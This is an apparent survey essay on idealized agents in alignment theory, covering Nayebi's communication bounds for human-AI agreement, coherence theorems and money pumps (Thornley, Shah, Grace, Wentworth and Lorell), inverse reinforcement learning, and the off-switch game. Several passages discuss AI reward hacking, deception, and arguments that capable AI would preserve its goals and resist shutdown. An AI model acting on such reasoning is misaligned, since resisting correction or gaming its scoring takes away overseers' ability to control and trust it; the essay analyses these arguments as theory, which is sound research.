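Suppose a monopolist sells 50 tons of a chemical a year, and competition would raise this to 100. In an ideal market, producers would compete and pay for their pollution, and they would sell 60 tons. If the government can't make anyone pay for pollution, breaking up the monopoly satisfies one more condition of the ideal market but moves output from 10 tons below the best level to 40 tons above it.

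Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) make the same point about a single person with their example of Professor Procrastinate. An editor invites the professor to review a book, and nobody is better qualified. If he accepts and writes the review, the result is worth 10. If he declines, someone else writes a slightly worse one, worth 5. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, which is worth 0. An ideal version of the professor would accept, but Jackson and Pargetter conclude that the actual professor should decline.

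Some philosophers object that this excuses the professor too easily, since he could accept and then write the review. Jackson and Pargetter agree that he ought to accept *and write*, but deny that he ought to accept, given what he would do next. Their answer is more useful to an editor who needs a review. If the professor has a probability p of writing, accepting is worth 10p, so he should accept only if p is above one half. The assumption that he is perfectly diligent could be true of someone, but it is a misleading idealization because removing it changes the advice.

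Suppose the professor also underrates himself, and for that reason would decline:

| | Writes what he promises | Procrastinates |
|---|---|---|
| Knows he is the best reviewer, so accepts | 10 | 0 |
| Underrates himself, so declines | 5 | 5 |

He starts in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, with 5. Correcting only his opinion of himself would make him more like the ideal professor but leave the editor with nothing, because his modesty had kept his procrastination from harming the editor. Correcting only his procrastination would make no difference until he also learned how well qualified he is.

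Anyone who argues that something is better because it is closer to an ideal needs to show that correcting one fault doesn't make the remaining faults more harmful. This matters for coherent extrapolated volition, which idealizes people in several ways at once. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred. If an AI modelled Fred as thinking faster but left his hatred alone, it would extrapolate a better-planned murder. Similarly, an AI with slightly wrong goals could do more damage if its designers improved its planning but not its goals.

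Another approach is to drop the ideal and specify what would be good enough. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, follows Simon by asking only that an AI's behaviour be "almost always acceptable", though not necessarily optimal, for almost everyone it affects. Minai thinks nobody can do better, because the autonomy and creativity that make an AI useful also enable it to deceive and disobey. A satisficing standard like this depends on where designers set the aspiration level. A system that handled a billion requests a day and behaved acceptably 99.99 percent of the time would still misbehave 100,000 times a day.

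### How much communication agreement takes

Researchers can also use ideal agents to study how hard a problem is. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi did this in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and its revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), to examine how much communication people and AI systems need to reach agreement.

Suppose Alice and a robot are each estimating how good the result of a task will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The world could be in any of D states. Each has some information about which state the world is in, and they start with different probabilities for the states. They take turns announcing their current estimates. When the robot announces 0.7, Alice can rule out every state in which it would have announced something else. They agree once their estimates differ by at most ε with a probability above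 1 − δ.

For N perfectly rational agents with unlimited computation and M tasks, Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most a constant times

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

With two agents and one task, this is proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²). If ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. But if thirty yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about a billion, and each additional fact doubles it. The D term appears because the agents start with different probabilities. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents who start with the same probabilities can agree in a number of messages that doesn't depend on D.

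This upper bound shows that about a billion messages would be enough, not that the agents need that many. Nayebi also proves a lower bound. For some tasks and starting probabilities, every method of communicating takes a number of bits at least proportional to MN² log(1/ε). Telling someone a number between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth takes about ten bits, however clever both people are, and a thousand unrelated numbers take about 10,000 bits. Nayebi concludes that we should try to align AI with a short list of values, not with everything people care about.

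The N² in the lower bound is less convincing. In the 2025 version's proof, each agent has a number and all of them must estimate the total. The proof counts the necessary bits separately for each pair of agents, but one agent could collect everyone's number and send back the total. A hundred agents would then need 198 messages, although they form 4,950 pairs. The communication needed in this example grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents, not its square. The conclusion about a long list of values doesn't depend on this part of the proof.

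The lower bound that holds for every method also doesn't depend on D, the number of states. Nayebi proves a lower bound that does depend on D for a narrower class of methods, in which the agents first establish shared starting probabilities and no single bit is very strong evidence. So how the agents communicate partly determines whether a large number of states must make agreement slow.

### Agreement between limited agents

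Nayebi then considers agents with limited computation, who can only evaluate particular outcomes and draw samples from one another's beliefs. To interpret a message, such an agent simulates what the sender might have said. This includes simulating how the sender interpreted the previous message, and so on. If each step takes 100 samples, a conversation of ten messages can take 100^10, or 10^20, samples. Nayebi's upper bound on the time therefore grows exponentially with D and with the number of agents and tasks.

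In one example, two agents start with the same probabilities and have a single task, and ε and δ are both one half, so the standard of agreement is very loose. The bound still has about 19 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the universe has about 80. But the agents must also roughly imitate unlimited reasoners. A yes-or-no test of their messages may come out "yes" up to 50 percentage points more or less often than it would for unlimited reasoners. People who want to agree don't attempt even a rough imitation, so we can't infer from the bound how long they would take.

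Nayebi makes the messages in this model noisy as a simple way to represent hidden intentions. The proof requires suitably smooth noise to guarantee that the agents agree at all.

Nayebi does prove a minimum number of samples for methods that rely on this kind of sampling, and it can be huge when two agents disagree only about a very rare state. If that state is a disaster that happens once in a million cases, they should expect to need about a million samples before they notice the disagreement. Testers who know where to look could find it much sooner, and Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous. Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how people score it, is "globally inevitable". That goes further than the proof, which shows that samplers will miss rare states but not that an AI will find and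 exploit them.

### Whether a warning for ideal agents applies to real ones

Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for ideal agents, it "can only be harder" for real ones. The Professor Procrastinate case is consistent with this. The ideal professor could also have declined and got 5, so his best result was at least as good as the actual professor's. The case shows only that the actual professor would have been wrong to copy the ideal professor's choice.

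The same reasoning supports Nayebi's inference about lower bounds. An agent with unlimited computation can run any program that a limited agent can. If two limited agents could agree after exchanging a thousand bits, two unlimited ones could do the same by imitating them. So if a task takes unlimited agents at least a million bits, it takes limited agents at least that many. Upper bounds don't carry over, because a method that is fast for unlimited agents may be useless to limited ones.

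The inference also assumes that the real agents differ from the ideal ones only in computing power. A credulous Alice who adopts whatever estimate the robot announces will agree with it after one message. A perfectly rational Alice can't do this, because she has to take her own evidence into account. Nayebi's bounds therefore apply to agreement that people reach by weighing evidence. Agreement through credulity takes less communication, but it is hardly what anyone wants from alignment.

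Limits can also help agents whose interests conflict. Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, and in each round they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. In the last round, neither has a reason to cooperate, because nothing comes afterwards. Both know this, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the first round. Perfectly rational players therefore defect every time and get 100 points each. But a player whose memory is too small to count to 100 can't plan to defect in the last round. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that players with limited memory can have an equilibrium in which they cooperate in almost every round, which would earn them close to 300 points each. Players with unlimited memory could use the same simple strategies, but each would gain by switching to a better one.

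Nayebi's agents have no such temptation, because they are trying to agree. A similar argument about AI systems that bargain or compete with people would need separate support, because those systems' limits might make cooperation easier.

### Whether there is an ideal to approximate

All these comparisons assume we know what ideal reasoning is. The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned this in his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality". He thought many people working on alignment treated intelligence like momentum, when it might be more like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, but biologists have no simple formula for an animal's fitness, which depends on its whole body and its environment. One animal can be fitter than another without there being such a thing as a perfectly fit animal. If reasoning is like that, there may be no perfectly rational agent for reasoners to approach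 as they improve, and no single correct way to make a person's mind more powerful and then determine what she values.

One reader answered that the astronomers who assumed planets move in circles were wrong, but their successors found the right laws, while anyone who thought the planets too messy for mathematics would have found nothing. Ngo replied that this worked because planets do obey simple laws, and that sociologists who studied happiness the same way might spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

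*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the dispute, describes another objection, made by the researcher Rohin Shah. Programmers can build a search engine without thinking about the logic gates in their computers, because the gates almost always do exactly what theory predicts. With a less precise theory, such as a theory of good management, people can still draw direct conclusions, but they can't safely build several layers on it. Shah expects theories of rationality to remain imprecise and thinks that real AI systems are several layers removed from them. On this view, even a true theory of rationality might do little to make an AI safe.

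Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, was willing to accept that rationality is more like fitness than like momentum. Biologists can't calculate an animal's fitness precisely, but they still need the theory of evolution, and they have used the idea of fitness to build further theories, such as the one that explains why animals help their relatives. Demski also said that agent foundations, the study of what agents are in general, mostly tries to replace perfect rationality with something that could exist in the physical world. Ngo doubted that researchers would get far this way if the ideal they started from was incoherent.

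Logical induction is some evidence for Demski's side. Its inventors started from an ideal that no program can meet and arrived at a standard that one can, so a contradictory idealization can still be a useful starting point. But their algorithm is far too slow to use, and the result doesn't yet show that theories of this kind can predict what a real AI will do.

The dispute resumed in August 2025, when Alex Altair wrote in *Agent foundations* that it was hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work, since the powerful agents he wanted to understand did not exist yet. An anonymous commenter objected that people and current AI models do exist, and that a theory of agency should apply to them. The commenter argued that for every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, vastly more look similar and fail, and that researchers can tell them apart only by experiment. Another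 reader pointed out that Alan Turing's theory of computation and many of Einstein's ideas had come from thinking about first principles. The commenter answered that scientists accepted physical theories like Einstein's only after testing them, and suspected that computation was unusually easy to formalize.

The commenter seems right to demand tests of any theory meant to predict real systems, but the theory may not have to be either simple or useless. Bounded optimality has a one-line definition, but Russell and Subramanian expect that the best program for a given machine may be "neither elegant nor illuminating". So there could be a simple account of what makes one agent better than another even if there is no simple account of how good agents think. Ngo has since moved close to the view he criticized in 2018.

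## Theorems about exploitation and the claim that capable agents maximize utility

Some alignment researchers think that mathematics already shows capable agents to have one simple thing in common. They argue that incoherent preferences leave an agent open to exploitation, and that a capable agent would not stay open to it. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument in three steps:

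1. If we can't represent an agent as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. This is a strategy that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about, and better in no way.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. We will therefore be able to represent them as maximizing expected utility.

People who use the argument often add that such systems would gather resources and resist anyone who tried to shut them down.

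### A money pump for circular preferences

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A woman prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Suppose each preference is strong enough that she would pay $50 for the taxi, and that she starts in San Jose:

| Ride | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| San Jose to San Francisco | She prefers San Francisco | $50 |
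| San Francisco to Oakland | She prefers Oakland | $100 |
| Oakland to San Jose | She prefers San Jose | $150 |

She is back in San Jose with $150 less, although she could have stayed there for free. The driver can now offer her the same three rides again.

This simple pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she knows that the driver will offer exactly these three rides, she can reason backwards. Once in Oakland, she would pay to go on to San Jose, which she likes less than San Francisco. So she pays only for the ride to San Francisco and stays there. Philosophers have designed other pumps meant to exploit even people who know every offer in advance. Johan Gustafsson published a book of them in 2022, with an argument for each axiom of expected utility theory.

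### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard theorem about these axioms in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. There are four axioms:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
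2. Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X after we mix both with the same chance of something else. If she prefers tea to coffee, she prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
4. Continuity: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If she prefers $20 to $10 and $10 to a broken leg, there is some chance of a broken leg small enough that she would accept it to get $20 instead of $10.

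The theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility scale on which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can find the scale by asking her about lotteries. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, we can score tea at 1 and water at 0. If she is indifferent between a certain coffee and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of tea and a 30 percent chance of water, coffee scores 0.7. We can then predict that she would choose coffee over an even chance of tea or water, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

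The theorem shows that someone who breaks an axiom has no such scale, but it doesn't mention exploitation or show that breaking an axiom makes her worse off. Thornley checked the other theorems that alignment researchers had cited and found the same problem or a related one. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, like those of the person who paid $105 for two tickets when only one could pay out, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility follow dominated strategies, but it assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive.

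Money pump arguments are supposed to connect the theorems to the claim that capable agents maximize utility. But these arguments have their own assumptions. The ones in Gustafsson's book for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, which is why Thornley concentrated on completeness.

### Indifference and gaps

An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to do something when faced with two options, because it can lack a preference between them without being indifferent. A person choosing between two pots of ten dollar bills doesn't care which she gets. Adding a dollar to either pot would make her prefer that pot, which shows that she was indifferent. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She may have no preference here either, but adding a dollar to the egg probably wouldn't make her prefer it.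 In that case, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

An expected utility maximizer has no preferential gaps. If she assigned the egg and the album the same utility, she would assign the egg plus a dollar a higher utility and prefer it to the album.

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against preference gaps. Here, A is the egg with a dollar, A− is the egg alone, and B is the album. The woman prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them.

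1. She starts with A. Someone offers to swap it for B, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer A.
2. The same person offers to swap B for A−, and she accepts again, since she doesn't prefer B.
3. She now has A− and could have kept A, so she has lost a dollar for nothing.

Her preferences allow these swaps but don't require them. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up A, she won't accept A−, so she keeps the album. The policy never makes her give up something she prefers, because she doesn't prefer A− to B.

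Thornley proves that this holds in general if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards. Suppose the policy forbids an option because it is worse than something she turned down, and the only other option is worse still. By transitivity, both are worse than what she turned down. She would have foreseen this and kept the earlier option, so she would never have reached this position.

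Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, which relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational now doesn't depend on options that are no longer available. If that principle holds, having once turned down A can't make it irrational to take A−, so the only way to be safe from the pump is to refuse the first swap. Thornley replies that even if this is true of ideal rationality, predicting that advanced AI will have complete preferences requires the further claim that it will ignore its past options. An AI with a memory could easily take them into account.

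### Replies to Thornley

Many of the replies concerned the title. One critic said that the theorems plainly do concern coherence, and that Thornley's reasoning would also imply that there are no impossibility theorems about voting. Thornley answered that people may call the theorems what they like. None of them shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies, which is what the argument needs.

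Another commenter found a mistake in the policy. Suppose the woman turns down $10 for a lottery ticket that is worth more on average. The ticket loses, and someone then offers her $9 for it. The policy would have her refuse, because $9 is less than the $10 she turned down. Thornley agreed, and limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

Charlie Steiner objected that an agent with this policy would look coherent from the outside. After giving up A for the album, the woman refuses A−, just as she would if she ranked the album above it. The more choices she makes, the more of her comparisons look settled. The reply in the discussion was that each choice settles only a few comparisons, so she might take a very long time to act as if her preferences were complete, or might never do so. Steiner's point still matters for predictions about a system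 that has been running for years. But if the system comes to act on a single scale, that scale will depend on the order in which it received its offers.

Critics also asked for an example of a powerful AI with gaps in its preferences. One suggested that such an AI could be as irrelevant as a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Others gave more realistic possibilities. Comparing every option with every other might take an AI too much effort, or it might learn its values from people, who seem to have many gaps. An agent could also want more apples and more bananas without having any rate at which it would trade one for the other.

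We can describe an agent like that with several utility scales. It prefers one option to another only if every scale ranks the first higher, much as a committee might act only on unanimous votes. Thornley cited a theorem along these lines. So even if we accept every other axiom, the agent may act like a committee rather than a single maximizer. One commenter thought the difference was minor because an agent with one trivial gap in its preferences is almost an expected utility maximizer, but an agent can have any number of gaps, and one with many may behave quite differently.

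Thornley's least plausible assumption is that the agent knows all its future offers, and Thornley later became less confident that this is reasonable for AI systems. But an agent with complete preferences can also lose out if its forecasts are wrong. It might turn down $10 because it expects an offer of $11, and then be offered only $9.

### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

About four years before Thornley's essay, Rohin Shah had raised a different objection. Even if an AI does maximize expected utility, Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argued that this tells us nothing about what it will do. Take any agent at all, and let h be everything that has happened so far. Define its utility function as

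U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, so over a hundred steps it gets 100. Anything that acts differently even once gets at most 99. So the agent maximizes this function whatever it does.

Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. It maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, and nobody can exploit it. Yet it doesn't pursue a goal in the ordinary sense, and it has no use for money or power. It might contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. If expected utility maximization is compatible with every kind of behaviour, we can't infer from it that an AI will resist being switched off.

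Shah objected only to inferring goals from intelligence. An AI with an explicit utility function in its code would probably pursue goals, because a function that someone wrote down is likely to be simple, and simple functions tend to produce goal-directed behaviour. People may also choose to build goal-directed systems because they are useful. These are good reasons to expect AI systems with goals, but they depend on how engineers build AI rather than on a theorem.

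### Coherence over time

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, broadly agreed with Shah and looked for a definition of coherence that would exclude some behaviour. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, between outcomes of which only one can happen. The taxi passenger makes several choices, one after another. To call her behaviour incoherent, we have to decide what her preferences are about. Ngo considered two answers:

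| What she cares about | Is the $150 circle incoherent? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world at each moment | Yes, if she could have stayed put | Leaves out many ordinary goals |
| The whole course of events | No, she may simply like round trips | No behaviour is ever incoherent |

Preferences about states seem closer to what Omohundro's example requires, but they exclude goals most of us would consider sensible. Ngo imagines someone who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world would show whether she had succeeded, since the records for some years may be missing or false. Shah suggests a musician who wants to play a whole song, and who would not be satisfied if he played only the last note and wrongly believed he had played the rest.

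The passenger also doesn't return to exactly the same state. When she gets back to San Jose, she is a little older and remembers the journey. Strictly speaking, she has never faced the same choice twice, so she can't have chosen inconsistently. We ignore such differences because they don't matter to us, but no theorem rules out an AI that cares about them a great deal.

Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, accepting that the term is subjective. He later wrote that he no longer trusted the two definitions, though he still stood by the general argument. His examples still show that someone has to choose which differences between outcomes count. This is a smaller problem in practice than in theory, because it would be very strange for a company to build an AI that crossed the bay all day to collect memories of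 taxis.

### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, avoid Shah's construction by fixing in advance what the agent cares about. In their setting, the agent moves through a series of states, each action has only one possible result, and only the final state has value. They prove that some behaviours are optimal only if every final state is equally good, in which case all behaviours are optimal.

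Suppose a robot can move each minute to any of three rooms, a kitchen, a hall or a study, and all that matters is which room it is in at ten o'clock. If the robot always stays where it is, its behaviour can be optimal only if all three rooms are equally good. When it starts in the kitchen, it could go to the hall but doesn't, which is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as good as the hall. When it starts in the hall, the reverse must hold, so the two rooms are equally good. The same reasoning applies to the study. A robot that always goes to the kitchen, by contrast, behaves optimally if the kitchen is the best room.

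Nobody trades with the robot or tries to take its money, so the theorem answers the common objection that real agents will rarely meet anyone running a money pump. The theorem also applies to imperfect agents. If each of the robot's choices may fall short of the best by up to one point, the robot can stay put only if the values of the rooms differ by at most one point.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence rules out some behaviour when an agent acts now for a distant goal. If we could also assign rewards to each step along the way, any behaviour would be optimal again. They call the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. If the robot didn't know which room it was in, the proof would fail.

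The theorem doesn't answer Thornley, though, because it infers equal value from opposite choices. Suppose the woman keeps the album when someone offers her the egg, with or without the dollar, and keeps either version of the egg when someone offers her the album. The only scale that makes all these choices optimal gives the three options the same score, so it leaves out her preference for the extra dollar. Wentworth and Lorell say that their theorem concerns the preferences an agent's choices reveal. The theorem shows that no single informative scale fits her choices, but not that she has lost anything she wanted.

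A reader of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligent AI to have a utility function that depends only on the final state. The theorem assumes this, so it can't explain why we should expect it. One could answer by looking at how developers train AI systems. A system has more reason to care about the end result if it earns its reward only for finishing a long task than if it earns reward for each step.

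### Incentives to become coherent

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepted that any behaviour could be coherent, but denied that this makes coherence uninformative, since it may still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. In Grace's view, what matters is whether an agent's behaviour fits the preferences it actually has, not whether an observer could invent other preferences that fit.

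One of Grace's examples is an AI assistant that arranges a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted this exact series of deals. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change if it notices.

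The pressure may also come from designers, who may correct an AI that wastes money, or from more coherent competitors, which may outperform it. Grace expects this pressure to make an agent more effective at roughly what it already wanted, since an agent that works for something one day and against it the next gets less done. An agent that would accept any price between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve. It is much less likely to start caring strongly about one particular sequence of trades.

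The ball example is close to a preferential gap, and here Grace and Thornley seem to disagree. Thornley's policy would protect the agent from loss without requiring it to settle on a price. If the policy takes few resources to follow, the agent has no strong incentive to close the gap. If tracking every rejected offer takes many resources, or if designers want predictable prices, a single scale may be the easier solution.

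Grace notes that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution haven't made humans coherent. The pressure may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences. Still, this argument is better than the one Shah attacked, because it is about what usually happens and doesn't need a theorem that covers every agent.

### Whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation

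Yudkowsky's own version of the argument doesn't require a perfect agent either. In the summary that Ngo quotes, Yudkowsky claims that strong and general optimization should remove violations of coherence that are "so easily computed as to be humanly predictable". We should then not be able to predict any particular violation.

This claim is plausible for much the same reason that a beginner can't predict a grandmaster's next blunder. If she could see it coming, so could the grandmaster. But grandmasters still blunder, and the claim is consistent with a very capable AI having many inconsistencies that are too hard for us to find. Shah adds that such an AI might also keep some that aren't worth fixing. So the claim supports a warning against relying on outwitting the AI more than it supports a description of how the AI works.

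It also covers only violations that leave the agent worse off. We might easily notice that an AI has no preference between an egg and an album, even after we add a dollar to one of them. If the AI remembers what it has turned down, this gap in its preferences doesn't harm it, and there is no obvious reason to expect optimization to remove the gap. We also can't conclude that the AI cares about power or its own survival just because it makes no visible mistakes.

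In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales also concludes that the argument from exploitation fails, though he thinks studying how it fails can help us decide how to model advanced AI. One difficulty for the argument is that avoiding exploitation in practice is easier than being immune to it in principle. A commenter on Thornley's essay pointed out that a system that forecasts well could avoid most money pumps. Its occasional losses might matter less to it than the values it would have to give up to become coherent. For example, a woman who loves both her sons and can't rank them might prefer losing a dollar now and then to assigning each of them a score.

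### Whether rationality forbids dropping a goal

Omohundro argued that an AI that maximizes expected utility would try to prevent anyone from changing its utility function, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. Ngo accepted the point for very capable systems, but observed that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. For example, the axioms allow someone to prefer tea today and coffee tomorrow.

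Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that this kind of rationality gives an agent any reason to preserve its goals. They argue that being rational about means requires taking suitable steps towards the goals one has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take suitable steps towards any goal it has. If a man stops wanting to be a pianist, he isn't being irrational when he stops practising.

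This seems right about goals that fade, but it is less convincing when the agent chooses whether to drop its goal. If Häggström's paperclip maximizer has to decide at noon whether to delete its goal at one o'clock, it will refuse, because at noon it still wants paperclips. But the refusal follows from how the agent evaluates its actions, including those that change its own goals, and rationality alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will evaluate them that way.

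### Missing premises

The argument from exploitation doesn't depend on a contradictory idealization. A program that assigns scores to three drinks and always picks the lottery with the highest average score satisfies all four axioms. No machine could score every possible history of the universe, but the argument only requires that an AI's choices fit some set of scores, even if the AI never calculates with them.

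The conclusion is empty if the scale may measure anything, because it is then true even of the twitching robot. If the scale must measure distant results, the conclusion is informative, but the theorems don't establish it. That would require showing separately that the AI's preferences will have no lasting gaps and that it cares mainly about distant results. Training may well make the second claim true of many systems. Completeness is a misleading idealization in this argument because, although an agent can have complete preferences, it can also avoid exploitation without them.

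In 2024, Thornley proposed using gaps in preferences to design AI systems that have no preference between shutting down sooner and later, so that they would not sacrifice anything to influence when they shut down. If the argument from exploitation had worked, any sufficiently capable system would have had to give up such gaps.

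## Models that infer what people want from imperfect choices

Another reason for an AI to accept shutdown is that it is unsure what people want and can learn from their corrections. For this to work, the AI has to infer people's goals from what they do, and people make mistakes.

### Why a learner needs a model of mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function, which scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The simplest methods assume that she behaves optimally. Others assume that she is noisily rational, meaning that she usually picks the better option and errs less often when more is at stake. A common formula gives the probability that she picks one option over another as

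1 / (1 + e^(−d/β)),

where d is how much better that option is and β measures how noisy her choices are.

Suppose Priya orders a takeaway on nine evenings out of ten and cooks on the tenth. With β set to 1, the formula fits these choices if a takeaway is better for her than cooking by 2.2. An AI that relied on this model would order takeaways for her.

But Priya is also saving for a holiday, and she may give future pleasures only half their weight when she decides. Suppose a takeaway gives her 6.2 units of pleasure tonight but takes 8 units from her holiday. She feels that loss as only 4, so the takeaway seems better by 2.2, and she orders it nine times in ten. Counted in full, the loss leaves her worse off by 1.8. Both models predict her behaviour equally well, but they lead to opposite advice. Watching her for another year wouldn't help, because more evenings would average out her random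 errors but not an error she makes every time, which looks like a preference.

### One behaviour, any goal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed how far this problem extends. They describe a person's behaviour as p(R), the result of applying a planning method p to a goal R. The method includes all her skill and biases. They imagine a learner that already knows what she would do in every possible situation and only has to work out which method and goal produced her behaviour.

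Suppose Ivan always chooses coffee over tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Ivan's goal | His planning method |
|---|---|
| Coffee is good, tea is bad | Choose the best option |
| Coffee is bad, tea is good | Choose the worst option |
| Neither matters | Choose coffee, whatever the goal |

Each row predicts all of Ivan's choices. The method in the last row ignores the goal, so it would predict the same choices with any other goal. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goal. A goal that rewards Ivan for whatever he does, like the one Shah gave the twitching robot, would also fit his choices.

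More observation can resolve milder ambiguities. If Ivan might be reaching for a cup only because it is nearest, the learner can move the cups and observe him again. But Armstrong and Mindermann's learner is already given what Ivan would do wherever the cups are, so observing him again would add no information.

An AI that acts on the wrong goal can lose much of the value at stake. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that if the worst possible mistake would lose 10 points of value, then whatever the AI does, it would lose at least 5 under some goal it can't rule out.

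### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this rule, Occam's razor, would pick out a person's real goal. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the method and the goal:

1. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour. Its program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
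2. The absurd pairs need hardly anything more. "Do this, whatever the goal" adds a line or two, so such pairs are among the simplest that fit.
3. A realistic pair also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are, which makes it longer.
4. Reversing both the goal and the method takes two minus signs, so a realistic pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second and fourth steps for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could invent a language that encodes the realistic pair as a single symbol, but they would already have to know which pair that is. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result.

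The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by citing an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic model would have to include details like that. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. This is decent evidence, but the result is damaging even without it, because if simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite, an AI that relies on simplicity might do the reverse of what people want.

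Assuming the learner has complete knowledge of people's behaviour is a harmless idealization here, because a real AI would know less and so could infer no more. But the idea of an AI that infers people's goals from behaviour alone, with no assumptions about how they plan, is contradictory, so no amount of data or computing power would make such an AI possible.

### Adding assumptions about people

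People infer one another's goals all the time, and they often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as sensible behaviour. An AI can't learn these from observation alone, so designers would have to build some in. An AI that extrapolates our values by correcting our beliefs would need them too.

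If we make only the weak assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can dismiss the idea that Ivan hates coffee, but we can't determine whether Priya is better off cooking.

Psychology can help with cases like hers. Owain Evans and colleagues built particular biases, including short-sighted planning and steep discounting of the future, into their models and inferred people's biases and preferences together. Another approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. They are less hopeful about explaining errors as an efficient use of limited minds, because they think this would be extremely difficult in practice and assumes that our goals are roughly those of evolution.

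An experimenter could ask Priya on Sunday to choose her dinners for the week. If she chose to cook, he would know that her choices depend on when she makes them. He would still have to judge whether her Sunday choice or her dinner-time choice better expresses what she wants. Asking her which one does is sensible, but her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and people's statements about their values can change with the order of the questions.

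Examining how someone reaches a decision may also help reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a full house in a poker game against Bob and has to call or fold. If she wants his money, she may call because her cards will probably win. If she wants to flatter him by losing, she may call because his confidence suggests he has a better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action through different calculations, so someone who could read the calculations might tell which goal she had. With a human Alice, we would first have to know which processes in her brain represent her cards and which represent Bob's confidence.

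### The off-switch game

In an assistance game, a person and a robot share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of guesses about the function and learns more from what the person does. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares this to telling an AI to maximize whatever is written on a paper in a sealed envelope. If the AI guesses that the paper says "paperclips" and its owner says it doesn't, the AI stops making them.

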